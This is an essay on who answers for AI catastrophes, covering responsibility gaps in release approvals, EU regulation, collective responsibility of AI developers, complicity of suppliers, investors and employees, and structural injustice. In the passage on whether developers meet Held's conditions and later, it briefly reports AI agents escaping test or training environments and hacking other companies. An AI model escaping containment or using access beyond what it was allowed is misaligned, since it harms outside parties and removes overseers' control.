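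Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure can rule out diffusion only if, however events unfold, one person eventually has the power to choose any of the possible outcomes alone. With only two people, one of them must have this power from the start. So if everyone keeps some real influence to the end, some outcomes will have several people responsible for them. The proof does not cover secret ballots, where people vote without knowing how the others voted.

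Several people can each be responsible for a decision they share. Suppose Alder requires its head of safety and then its chief executive to approve each release. If Alder releases a dangerous model, both are responsible, because either could have stopped it. Alder could avoid spreading responsibility by letting the chief executive decide alone, but that would remove a useful check. The main danger is that each approver will rely on the other to check the model carefully.

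Suppose that *withdrawing* a model also needs both people: the head of safety must propose it and the chief executive must approve it. She says nothing, and the model does harm. She could not have guaranteed its withdrawal, because he might have refused, and he could not act without her proposal. By the strict definition, nobody is responsible. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, find the same gap where a clemency board and then a governor must both agree to spare a prisoner.

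*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) offers a way to close this responsibility gap. On its account, the head of safety is responsible for nobody being accountable, because if she had proposed withdrawal, the chief executive would have had to answer for refusing. Jiang and Naumov prove that when each person acts once, in turn, somebody is always responsible at some level, either for the bad outcome, for the lack of anyone responsible for it, or for a similar gap at a higher level. Under Braham and van Hees's test, the head of safety is responsible for the harm itself, since proposing withdrawal would have made it less likely. The gap therefore comes partly from a definition under which people are responsible only if they could have guaranteed that the harm was prevented.

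The example suggests that releasing a model should require several people's agreement, but any one of them should be able to withdraw it. Then everyone who could have withdrawn a dangerous model has to answer for leaving it in use. However, one overcautious person can also take a useful product away from its customers.

### From the training team to the toolmaker

Inside an AI company, the knowledge needed to recognize a danger can easily be split among different teams. Suppose Alder's training team had noticed that the model acted too quickly when sensor readings conflicted. The evaluation team had planned 160 tests but had time for only 40, none with conflicting readings. The sales team knew that a customer would use the model on a power grid. The executives who approved the release read a one-page summary that reported no serious failures.

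Nobody knew enough to predict the blackout, but that leaves no real gap in responsibility. Whoever cut the testing from eight weeks to two should have expected the shorter testing to miss something, and whoever wrote the summary should have mentioned the 120 missing tests.

Knowledge is harder to bring together when it is split between companies than when it is held within one. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines how the European Union's AI Act divides duties among the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a system built on it, and the deployer. The model's provider usually has more technical expertise but can't foresee every risk of connecting the model to particular tools. The other companies know how they will use the system but depend on the model's provider for information about the model's weaknesses.

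An amendment adopted in June 2026 partly addresses this. If Dale turned Alder's general-purpose agent into a high-risk system, Dale would become its legal provider, and Alder would have to disclose known failures and give Dale technical access for testing. But Alder would have neither duty if it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the agent for high-risk uses. A company that knows its customers ignore such a warning should not be able to rely on it.

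The makers of outside tools often don't fit any of the Act's categories. If a small firm wrote the software that passed the faulty reading to Alder's agents, the Act would rely mainly on contracts to make that firm share information. For risks that arise when several companies' agents interact, Gardhouse and colleagues suggest pooling information in the EU's AI Office. That would help only if the office, which had about 125 staff in late 2025, had enough experts to use the information.

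### Names, records and dissent

Since 2016, Britain's *senior managers regime* has required each top manager at a bank to have a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. Regulators can punish a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach of the rules in one of those areas. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the supplier running the system was ready.

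The case is encouraging for AI because Abarca could not avoid a penalty by blaming the supplier. But the penalty came five years after the failure, and regulators have imposed few others like it. When the banking regulator reviewed the regime in 2020, nearly all the firms it surveyed said that behaviour had improved, though firms have an incentive to tell their regulator so. Naming an officer could also create a scapegoat, so an AI company's head of evaluation should be accountable for a release only if they had the power to delay it.

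Recorded sign-off would have helped in the Boeing case, where the jury had to decide whether an undocumented telephone call had happened. A useful record would state who had approved, who had objected, and which tests the company had skipped. Records also have a drawback. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites earlier research that people who expect to justify themselves become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. More caution may be welcome before the release of a dangerous model, but it does harm if engineers stop writing down their doubts.

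Protecting people who speak up is necessary but not enough. EU law protects whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act, and British regulators fined the chief executive of Barclays £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous complaint. At the FAA, experts stated their views, but their managers overruled them. A manager who overrules a safety objection should have to give written reasons and send both the objection and the reasons to someone outside the project, such as a board committee.

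A duty to pass on information would most directly address what went wrong at Boeing. The House committee thought the test pilot's slow reaction was a strong argument for requiring disclosure. At Alder, such a duty would require the training team to tell the evaluators about the conflicting readings, and Alder to tell Dale. It would also make blame easier to trace, because someone who has received a written warning can't claim not to have known.

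## Can an industry or research field be responsible as a group?

Boeing could admit responsibility for deceiving regulators because its directors had the authority to speak for it. Nobody has that authority for the AI industry, or for the researchers whose discoveries it uses. If a race between developers ended in catastrophe, each company might show that it had behaved reasonably given what its rivals were doing, but many people would still want to say the industry had failed. Philosophers disagree about whether a group with no one in charge can be responsible for anything.

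### Why a company can decide and an industry usually can't

Peter French argued in *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984) that a company can act in its own right because it has an internal decision structure, made up of an organization chart and rules that settle which decisions count as the company's. If Alder's release board approves a model under those rules, then Alder, and not just the people who voted, has released it.

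Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a similar idea in *Group Agency* (2011). On their account, an agent forms judgments about the world and acts on them to pursue its goals. A company does this through its procedures, and its decisions can differ from what most of its members want. Suppose Alder's three-member board may release a model only if the safeguards work and engineers can monitor it.

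| Board member | Do the safeguards work? | Can engineers monitor it? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two conditions separately, both pass and Alder releases the model, although two of the three members think it shouldn't. If it votes on the release itself, Alder holds the model back. So Alder's decision depends on its voting procedure as well as its members' opinions. Petersson (2007) makes this point in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility* against the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who would count any set of people as an agent whose beliefs and desires are just those of its members.

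An industry usually has no procedure for making decisions as a group. Every AI developer may have a view about slowing down, but those views don't amount to a decision by the industry. A trade association can make decisions, but normally only for its members. A research field is even less organized. Conference organizers can reject a paper, but they can't stop anyone from running the experiment.

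### Strangers on a train

In a 1970 article, "Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?", the philosopher Virginia Held argued that even strangers can be responsible as a group. In her main example, passengers in a subway car watch one man beat and strangle another. They could stop him if they acted together, but nobody does anything. They have no leader and had no reason to think of themselves as a group until the attack began. Held considered them responsible anyway, because any reasonable person could see what they needed to do and that doing it would very probably turn out well.

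Held treated cases differently when the right action is not obvious. Suppose passers-by want to free a man from a collapsed building but disagree about how to do it. They are responsible for failing to form a group that could choose a plan, since they obviously need to agree on one, but not for failing to carry out any particular rescue.

She also required people to be aware of what they are doing, as Schmid (2016) explains in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*. Someone who throws a bomb through a window is responsible for killing the person inside, even if he thought the house was empty, but someone who rings a doorbell without knowing it is wired to a bomb is not responsible for the death it causes.

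Stanley Bates doubted in 1971 that Held's groups were really random, because the people in her examples already had at least an informal way of discussing what to do. David Copp later argued, against a similar view, that a group can't be responsible for failing to act unless it has what it needs to act as a group. These objections matter less for AI developers, who have far more ways to organize than passengers on a train.

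### Must a duty belong to an agent?

A more basic objection is that only agents can have duties. A duty is supposed to guide whoever has it, and a crowd can't weigh reasons or decide to act on them. Stephanie Collins, in *Group Duties* (2019), and Holly Lawford-Smith, in "What 'We'?" (2015), therefore deny that unorganized groups have duties of their own. On Collins's view, each passenger has an individual duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. Once that group exists, it can have a duty to stop the attack.

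Three philosophers have answered the objection in different ways:

- **Bill Wringe** separates the question of who has a duty from the question of who must respond to it. The passengers can have the duty together, while each of them is the one who has to understand it and act.
- **Anne Schwenkenbecher** argues that people can hold a duty jointly if they can do something together and have reason to ask "What can we do?" instead of only "What can I do, given what the others will probably do?"
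- **Gunnar Björnsson** asks what would happen if everyone cared as much as morality requires. If the passengers did, they would look at one another, get up and pull the attacker away. That is enough, in his view, for stopping the attack to be their shared obligation.

Schwenkenbecher's two questions lead to different answers in a race. A developer that asks only what it can do alone will probably decide to keep going, because its rivals would overtake it if it slowed down. But if the developers ask what they can do together, they may decide that they should all slow down.

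Both sides would tell the passengers to do much the same thing, but they may disagree about when someone has done enough. If a developer's only duty is to help form a group, it might claim to have done its part by proposing a standards body that never formed. If the developers jointly owe the public a reduction in the danger, they have to try something else when the proposal fails. Collins could reply that a half-hearted proposal doesn't satisfy the individual duty either. That reply removes most of the practical difference, so a developer can't escape criticism just by pointing out that its industry is not an agent.

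### Do AI developers meet Held's conditions?

The leading developers know about the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks of AI and says that a commercial race can make them worse. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. The same month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

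Individual researchers may know much less. A graduate student who finds a cheaper way to train models may have no idea which company will use it or for what. That student is more like the person ringing the doorbell. Held's argument therefore applies more strongly to the few companies building the most capable models than to everyone who works on AI.

Those companies can communicate with one another. OpenAI said in September that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the three were exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers.

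Companies in an industry can also make promises together. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord with President Trump, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on a timetable. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, but faces no penalty for missing the deadline. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

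The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks people who openly and jointly commit to something can act as one body in that respect. The accord's six signatories arguably made such a commitment, but it consisted mostly of promises to have their own models checked. The accord does not make them a group that can decide when all of them should stop.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something closer to that on 30 November. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Within days, Kaplan objected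 to perplexity, OpenAI's preferred measure.

The developers are therefore more like the people outside the collapsed building than the passengers on the train. Some of their leaders agree that they need a common limit, but they disagree about how to set it. By Held's reasoning, they aren't yet responsible for failing to adopt a particular limit, but they are responsible if they fail to create a way of choosing one. They have started to create one, which counts in their favour, but they will still have failed if they are only discussing it when a catastrophe happens.

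Research fields have organized themselves before. In 1974 prominent biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and in 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. AI researchers would find this harder, because much of the most advanced work takes place inside competing companies that expect to profit from it.

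### Antitrust, secrecy and rivals who refuse

AI developers have a serious legal reason to be careful about agreeing to slow down. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that American courts normally treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output as illegal, whatever their reasons. Even if courts considered those reasons, they might be unsympathetic, as the Supreme Court was when it rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. Companies that lose such cases can owe three times the damage they caused.

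The features that would make a pause work, such as verification and penalties for cheating, also make it legally risky because they are evidence that the companies have made a binding agreement. Felstead thinks it would be easier to defend an arrangement in which each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses, though even that could be challenged. A developer that pauses on its own runs little antitrust risk.

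Other kinds of cooperation carry less antitrust risk. OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, compares the companies' safety work to airlines sharing safety information and doesn't expect it to need a waiver (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Companies can also jointly ask Congress to impose a limit. American antitrust law generally protects such requests, and Felstead notes that obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Antitrust law is therefore a reasonable excuse for not signing a private agreement to pause, but not for failing to share safety information or support a legal limit.

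There are also good reasons to distrust a broad exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, warned that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption may want to keep out competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, called the leading developers' plans a cartel under another name. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) dismisses the request for an exemption as a ruse. These criticisms are a reason for government to supervise any agreement, but they don't show that the danger is imaginary.

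Secrecy is a weaker excuse because the developers choose most of it. A company can't know whether its rivals have stopped training if they hide their work. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But the auditors the six companies are due to hire could test every company against the same limit and report only whether it had passed.

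The hardest excuse to assess is that someone else will refuse to slow down. Axios reports that American companies and officials fear losing their lead to China if they slow down alone. Schmid discusses a similar example by the philosopher Sara Rachel Chant, in which three people are pointing guns at one another while a child nearby is dying of thirst. They could save the child if each gave the child their last sip of water, but anyone who lowers a gun might set off the shooting. Chant concludes that none of them is individually responsible for the child's death, but that they are responsible together.

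When one party refuses to stop, how much that excuses the others depends on how far they could still reduce the risk without it. In the earlier example of three developers in a race, the risk of catastrophe was 12 percent. If two agreed to stop and the third carried on as it would have alone, the risk would fall to 2 percent, so the two would still have a strong reason to stop. If the three were substitutes for one another, the risk would fall only to 10 percent. A refusal is a much better excuse when the main danger is misuse of whichever model is available than when the danger comes from the race itself. It is also a poor excuse for a developer that has never made its rivals a serious offer.

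### What group responsibility would change

A court can't order "the AI industry" to pay damages, because the industry has no money of its own and nobody to answer the claim. Any payment or punishment has to fall on particular companies and people. Group responsibility would mainly change which defences work. A developer could no longer defend itself just by showing that its own models had added little to the danger, because investigators could also ask whether it had helped to set a common limit, and who had refused or delayed.

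A government can make the whole industry pay into a fund without blaming anyone, including the industry as a group. Tännsjö compares collective responsibility to strict liability and would allow groups to be punished for disasters they caused unintentionally. Petersson replies that strict liability exists mainly to compensate victims and prevent harm, not to blame people. A government could therefore charge every developer on those grounds and blame only those who knowingly failed to act.

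If the developers created a standards body that could order its members to stop, that body would probably count as an agent under List and Pettit's test. The public could then hold it responsible for setting a limit too high.

A member who objected is a problem for Held's view that if a collection of people is responsible for a failure, every member is responsible too, though perhaps to very different degrees. Schmid imagines a subway attacker who is too strong for any one passenger. You call the police and ask the other passengers to help you stop him, but they look away. Your group has failed, yet you don't seem even slightly to blame. Schmid concludes that the whole group still failed, but that the blame falls on those who refused. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg similarly recognized that a whole group can be liable when only some of its members are at fault, as the Internet Encyclopedia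 of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* explains. A developer that had done all it could might therefore have to contribute to a fund without deserving any blame.

Few leading developers could compare themselves to that passenger, who did everything he safely could and took no part in the attack. A company that calls for a slowdown while it trains its next model is still adding to the danger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made his appeal, so it's reasonable to ask whether a slowdown would have protected its lead. A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its motives than its proposals are. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training environment, and that the pause hurt its competitive position. It would be stronger evidence if a company accepted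 a limit that stopped its own next model and let an outside auditor enforce it.

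## What do suppliers, investors and employees answer for?

Alder could not have built its model without Flint's chips, its investors' money and its employees' work. Under the NESS test, nearly all of these contributions are causes of the blackout, although most of the contributors broke no rule. The moral charge against them is *complicity*, which means contributing to someone else's wrong.

### Joining in and helping

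In *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2017) distinguish accomplices from *co-principals*, who carry out a wrong together and are each fully responsible for the outcome. An accomplice makes a secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. The essay *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* illustrates the difference with a bank robbery. The lookout and the getaway driver are co-principals, while a teller who opens the vault at gunpoint only contributes and deserves no blame. Similarly, a researcher who improves facial recognition may contribute to later abuses of it, but consultants who install a tracking system for an oppressive regime are co-principals in what the regime does with it.

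The philosopher Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people who intentionally take part in a shared project answer for what the group does, regardless of how much difference each of them makes. His main case is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. Hundreds of planes started a firestorm that killed up to 25,000 people, and it would have burned much the same if any one crew had been absent. Kutz still holds every crew member accountable, because each meant to do his part in the raid.

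John Gardner, a legal philosopher, disagreed in "Complicity and Causality" (2007). He thought an accomplice must causally contribute to the wrong, and differs from the main wrongdoer only in contributing through the wrongdoer's actions. If nobody comes near the bank during a robbery, Kutz can hold the robbers' lookout accountable without further evidence, while Gardner would need to find some effect the lookout had, such as giving the robbers confidence.

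Kutz's view seems right about the lookout, but the causal view is more useful for suppliers such as Flint, which had no part in planning or testing Alder's model and sold the same chips to Alder's rivals. Employees are more like the bomber crews because they take part in a shared project, although few of Alder's staff joined a project of releasing models without enough testing.

### How bad is it to help?

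Lepora and Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) treats complicity as a matter of degree. How much blame an accomplice deserves depends on four things:

- **Gravity:** how bad the main wrong is.
- **Responsibility:** whether the accomplice acted freely, and knew or should have known both that they were contributing and that the act was wrong. If any of these is missing, there is no blame.
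- **Contribution:** how essential the help was, how close it came to the harm in the chain of causes, whether anyone could have reversed it, and whether the accomplice helped make the plan.
- **Shared purpose:** how far the accomplice wanted what the wrongdoer wanted.

The essay on their book gives the formula as:

blame = (responsibility × gravity × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

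An accomplice can therefore deserve blame without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. Lepora and Goodin consider it enough to contribute knowingly.

To apply the formula to the blackout, we treat Alder's decision to cut its testing as the main wrong and give it a gravity of 1. In this example, Elm, an investment fund, gave Alder its first $200 million, has a seat on its board, and urged it to release before Cedar did. Nadia, a safety researcher at Alder, objected to the cut but ran the shortened tests. The scores below are invented and do not yet reflect whether anyone else would have given the same help.

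| | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flint (chips) | 0: it sold freely but had no way to know about the testing | 0.2: necessary but remote | 0 | 0 |
| Elm (early money) | 0.8: it knew about the cut | 0.5: it funded the company and pressed for speed | 0.3: it wanted to beat Cedar even with less testing | 0.64 |
| Nadia (safety research) | 0.9: she knew the tests were too short | 0.1: her results helped the release go ahead | 0 | 0.09 |

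The ranking is more trustworthy than the numbers. Elm ranks far higher because it knew about the danger, had influence over the decision and pushed in the wrong direction, while Flint knew nothing about the cut and had only the influence of selling something necessary. If Alder's engineers had warned Flint about the shortened tests, Flint's responsibility might rise to 0.9 and its blame to 0.18. Most of Alder's other employees would score low on responsibility, because knowledge of the danger was split among several teams.

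The formula multiplies only its first half by gravity, so sharing a thief's purpose oddly adds as much blame as sharing a mass murderer's. Multiplying the second half by gravity too would fix this without changing the scores in the table.

### "Someone else would have done it"

Suppliers, investors and employees all say that someone else would have helped if they hadn't, and this is sometimes true. But it affects only how essential their help was, not how grave the wrong was or what they knew or wanted.

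Lepora and Goodin consider all the ways the wrong might have happened and weight each by its probability. They measure how central a contribution is by the share of these in which it would have been necessary. Suppose there was a 60 percent chance that another fund would have backed Alder if Elm had refused. Elm's money was then necessary in 40 percent of cases. If Elm's contribution score falls in proportion, from 0.5 to 0.2, its blame falls from 0.64 to 0.40. Even if another fund had been certain to invest, Elm would still bear 0.24 of blame for the purpose it shared.

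A supplier can seldom be certain that another would replace it. Lepora and Goodin discuss a firing squad in which four bullets hit the victim's heart at once. No single marksman made a difference, but each could have, because the other three guns might have jammed. They judge contributions by what people could have expected beforehand, so they count each shot as *potentially essential*. A chip maker that expects a rival to fill any order it refuses is in a similar position, because the rival might be short of stock or might also refuse.

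### Where courts draw the line

In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Bruno Tesch, whose company had supplied Auschwitz with Zyklon B, a cyanide pesticide. Tesch's deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and a technician, Joachim Drosihn, stood trial with him. The prosecution had to show that the company supplied the gas, that the camps used it to kill people, and that the accused knew this, but not that they wanted anyone to die. The court sentenced Tesch and Weinbacher to death. It acquitted Drosihn, apparently because no evidence showed that he could have influenced or stopped the deliveries.

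The US Supreme Court has recently required much more than knowledge for civil liability. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. The companies knew that the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and allegedly did too little to remove it. All nine justices ruled for the companies. They held that aiding and abetting requires consciously taking part in a wrong to help it succeed, and that the companies had treated the group much like their billions of other users.

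The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to American gun makers in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). Mexico alleged that the makers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. The Court, again unanimous, ruled that Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had assisted, and that failing to stop bad dealers was at most indifference.

In March 2026 the Court decided *Cox v. Sony*, a copyright case. A jury had awarded record companies $1 billion from Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers it knew were copying music illegally. The Court held that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way, which can be shown by its encouraging infringement or offering a service tailored to it, and not by its knowledge alone.

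Under these rulings, Flint would almost certainly not be liable for aiding Alder, since it sold a general-purpose product on ordinary terms. Its position would be weaker if it had designed a chip to help one customer avoid safety monitoring, or if, like Tesch, it had known that a particular customer was planning to kill people. The rulings concern helping someone else do wrong, so they would not stop anyone from suing Flint for its own negligence.

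Courts have good reason to require more than Lepora and Goodin do. If knowing that some customers will do harm were enough, every bank and telephone company would be liable for its customers' crimes. Blame burdens a supplier less than damages do, so it is reasonable to criticise a supplier for indifference even when no court would make it pay.

### Should suppliers and investors be exempt?

The Future of Life Institute's model bill exempts cloud providers and suppliers of tools and data from its strict liability for catastrophes. One argument for the exemption is that a supplier usually can't inspect a customer's model or order more testing. A supplier that had to pay for any catastrophe might refuse to serve small developers, or charge them far more. Putting liability on one company also simplifies insurance, as it does in nuclear law.

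However, exempting suppliers completely would give them no reason to ask questions and might leave victims unpaid. A few companies supply most of the advanced chips and large data centres, so they may be among the few outsiders able to stop a reckless developer. They would notice an unusually large order, and a cloud provider can shut down the computers a customer rents. Some suppliers are also richer than the developers they supply, so they could pay more of the victims' compensation.

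A conditional exemption from strict liability looks better than either extreme. Suppliers would qualify if they checked who their largest customers were and acted on specific warnings. A supplier that also owned part of a developer, or helped to set its release dates, would lose the exemption. Flint would keep the exemption.

Investors are already largely exempt, because shareholders normally lose only what they put in. If Alder does $1 trillion of damage, Elm loses its $200 million, but if Alder becomes the most valuable company in the world, Elm's gain has no upper limit. That gives Elm a reason to favour risks that the public would reject. Removing the limit on losses for every shareholder would be harsh on pension savers who know nothing about Alder, but that argument does not apply to an investor that had a board seat and pressed for less testing.

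Some investors limit what they will invest in. Norway's government pension fund, one of the world's largest investors, excludes companies that make certain products, including tobacco and nuclear weapons. It can also exclude a company if there is an "unacceptable risk" that the company contributes to or is responsible for serious harm, such as grave human rights abuses or severe environmental damage. These criteria concern future risk, and the fund doesn't have to show that its own money made any difference.

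The fund buys most of its shares from other investors, so the company receives nothing from those purchases. The fund's contribution is therefore tiny by Lepora and Goodin's measure, and the case for exclusion is closer to Kutz's view that people should not take part in a wrongful project. Elm's early money had a much larger effect, because Alder might never have started without it. One drawback of selling is that the investor can no longer vote for better safety.

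The Norwegian criteria have no category for dangerous AI, although the clause on serious harm might cover it. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended new ethical exclusions while it reviewed the rules, partly because those rules might have forced the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies. These companies make up a large part of the stock market, so excluding them is much harder than excluding a tobacco company.

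### Leaving a frontier developer

Employees disagreed publicly about their own position in autumn 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He said that people at Anthropic understand the danger but race anyway because they trust no rival to be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before his equity would have vested, which is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right.

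A month later, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, made the argument more general in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He concedes that employees have real reasons to stay, especially the information and resources they have there, but he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough. He also rejects the argument that each company must build such AI before a less moral one does, because he thinks none of them is ready to do it safely. Bengio runs LawZero, a nonprofit that wants to hire the people he is addressing, so he has an interest in persuading them. He also admits that he once believed what he needed to believe to continue his own research.

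In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before quitting, credits the company with sacrifices such as delaying its next large training run. But Zarkesh argues that if Anthropic's reason for pushing ahead is that its rivals are worse, its staff have a motive to keep thinking badly of those rivals, because trusting OpenAI more would make their own work harder to defend. People who rely on the argument that "someone worse would do it" should therefore be suspicious of how easily they believe it.

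### Reasons to stay

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at the company. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, and his admission that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that he does safety research there because he hopes it will make such outcomes less likely.

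The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the fullest case for joining an AI company in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), written before he started at Anthropic. He put the chance that the technology such companies are building destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thought the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence was that someone else might build it anyway. He still judged Anthropic more likely to help than to harm, because a leading developer can set good safety practices, share evidence of danger and support regulation. He also thought his own work there could do good even if he was wrong about the company.

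Carlsmith took seriously the objections that safety researchers who join a company may say less in public, absorb their colleagues' views, come to depend on the money, or make the company look more trustworthy than it is. He agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, and he tried to keep his finances independent of the company's success.

On Lepora and Goodin's account, someone can be complicit and still be right to help. *Grading complicity in Rwandan refugee camps* (2011) applies this account to aid groups that worked in camps run by perpetrators of the 1994 genocide, who used the refugees as human shields. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew in November 1994, while other groups stayed to treat people who would otherwise have died. Hugo Slim, in his review of *On Complicity and Compromise*, adds the example of Oskar Schindler,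 who contributed to the Nazi war effort while protecting more than a thousand Jews. According to a review of Gregory Mellema's *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, people in such cases need to know whether helping is justified, not only whether it is excusable.

Whether staying at an AI company is justified depends partly on the job. Suppose Nadia's work lowers the risk of a disaster by 0.5 percentage points more than her replacement's would, but her reputation helps Alder release models sooner, which raises the risk by 0.2 points. Her staying then lowers the risk by 0.3 points overall. If her replacement would be nearly as good, and her work lowered the risk by only 0.1 points more, her staying would raise the risk by 0.1 points overall.

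People who make models more capable usually defend themselves with the opposite argument, that a replacement would do the same work. Coxon made models more capable and Hubinger works on making them safe, so Coxon may have been right to leave and Hubinger right to stay. An employee who does both kinds of work can't assume that others could easily take over the harmful work but not the useful work.

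Employees who leave and employees who stay can also support each other. Coxon's resignation carried more weight because Hubinger and Marks confirmed parts of it while still employed there. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes former colleagues who feel they must either let less conscientious people take their place or risk taking part in enormous harm. Benton was instead about to join METR, to show that independent checks are possible. METR staff now have access at Anthropic similar to an employee's, so safety researchers can see much of the evidence without working for the company.

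Anyone who stays should decide in advance what would make them leave, such as a release after skipped tests or an order to keep quiet about a danger. Carlsmith wrote that if he concluded that the job was a mistake, he aspired to admit it and leave. Zarkesh did not fully see the bias in the case for staying until after leaving.

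## Who must act now, whatever their share of past blame?

Flint deserves no blame for Dale Power's blackout. But it is rich, it profits from the race between the developers, and its engineers understand the computers the models run on. It might therefore have some duty to help prevent the next blackout.

*Remedial responsibility* is a duty to put a bad situation right, whether or not one is to blame for causing it. A fire brigade must put out fires it did not start, while a bankrupt arsonist is to blame for burning down a house he can't afford to rebuild. Similar duties can apply to a danger that has not yet hurt anyone. Before a catastrophe there is no loss to divide and often no proven wrong, so a rule that only the guilty must pay would often leave prevention unfunded.

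### Sandy's search for an apartment

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed an influential account of such duties. In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003), she imagines a single mother, Sandy, whose landlord sells her building to a condominium developer. Sandy spends more than three hours a day commuting by bus to her job in a suburban mall. She can't afford the few apartments near it, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She spends her savings on a down payment for a car so that she can live further out, and finds a small apartment 45 minutes' drive from work. But the new landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, which she no longer has, so she may become homeless.

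Nobody in the story needs to break a rule. The landlord is allowed to sell his building, and the professionals who buy the condominiums just want to live near the centre. Young calls the result *structural injustice*, a harm that many people produce by acting within accepted rules, so that nobody can trace a particular part of it to a particular act. She would blame a landlord who discriminated against Sandy, but not everyone in the housing market. She thinks the people who take part in the process share a duty to change it.

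Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, bases the duty to act on a *social connection model* of responsibility, which she contrasts with the *liability model* used in courts. A court picks out a culprit, which usually clears the other suspects, and treats the harm as a departure from normal conditions. Under the social connection model, finding one party responsible does not clear the others, and the normal conditions are themselves open to question. This responsibility is mainly about the future, and people can fulfil it only by acting together.

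Young's example is the garment industry. The American retailer J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, separated from its customers by many layers of contracts. Factory owners said that competitors would undercut them if they paid higher wages, and Young accepts that many had little choice. If campaigners got one bad factory closed, two more would probably open elsewhere. Legal minimum standards for all factories would let a decent employer raise its standards without losing orders. Similarly, a common limit would let an AI developer test for longer without losing customers to a hastier rival.

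How much each participant should do depends on four things, which Godoy (2013), in *Reconceiving Responsibility*, lists from Young's posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice*:

- **Power:** people should concentrate on the processes they can influence most.
- **Privilege:** those who gain from the process can usually afford to change it. A rich shopper can pay more for a shirt than a poor one can.
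- **Interest:** victims have the most to gain from change and often know best what would help, so they share the duty too.
- **Collective ability:** people who already belong to a union or another organization can act together more easily.

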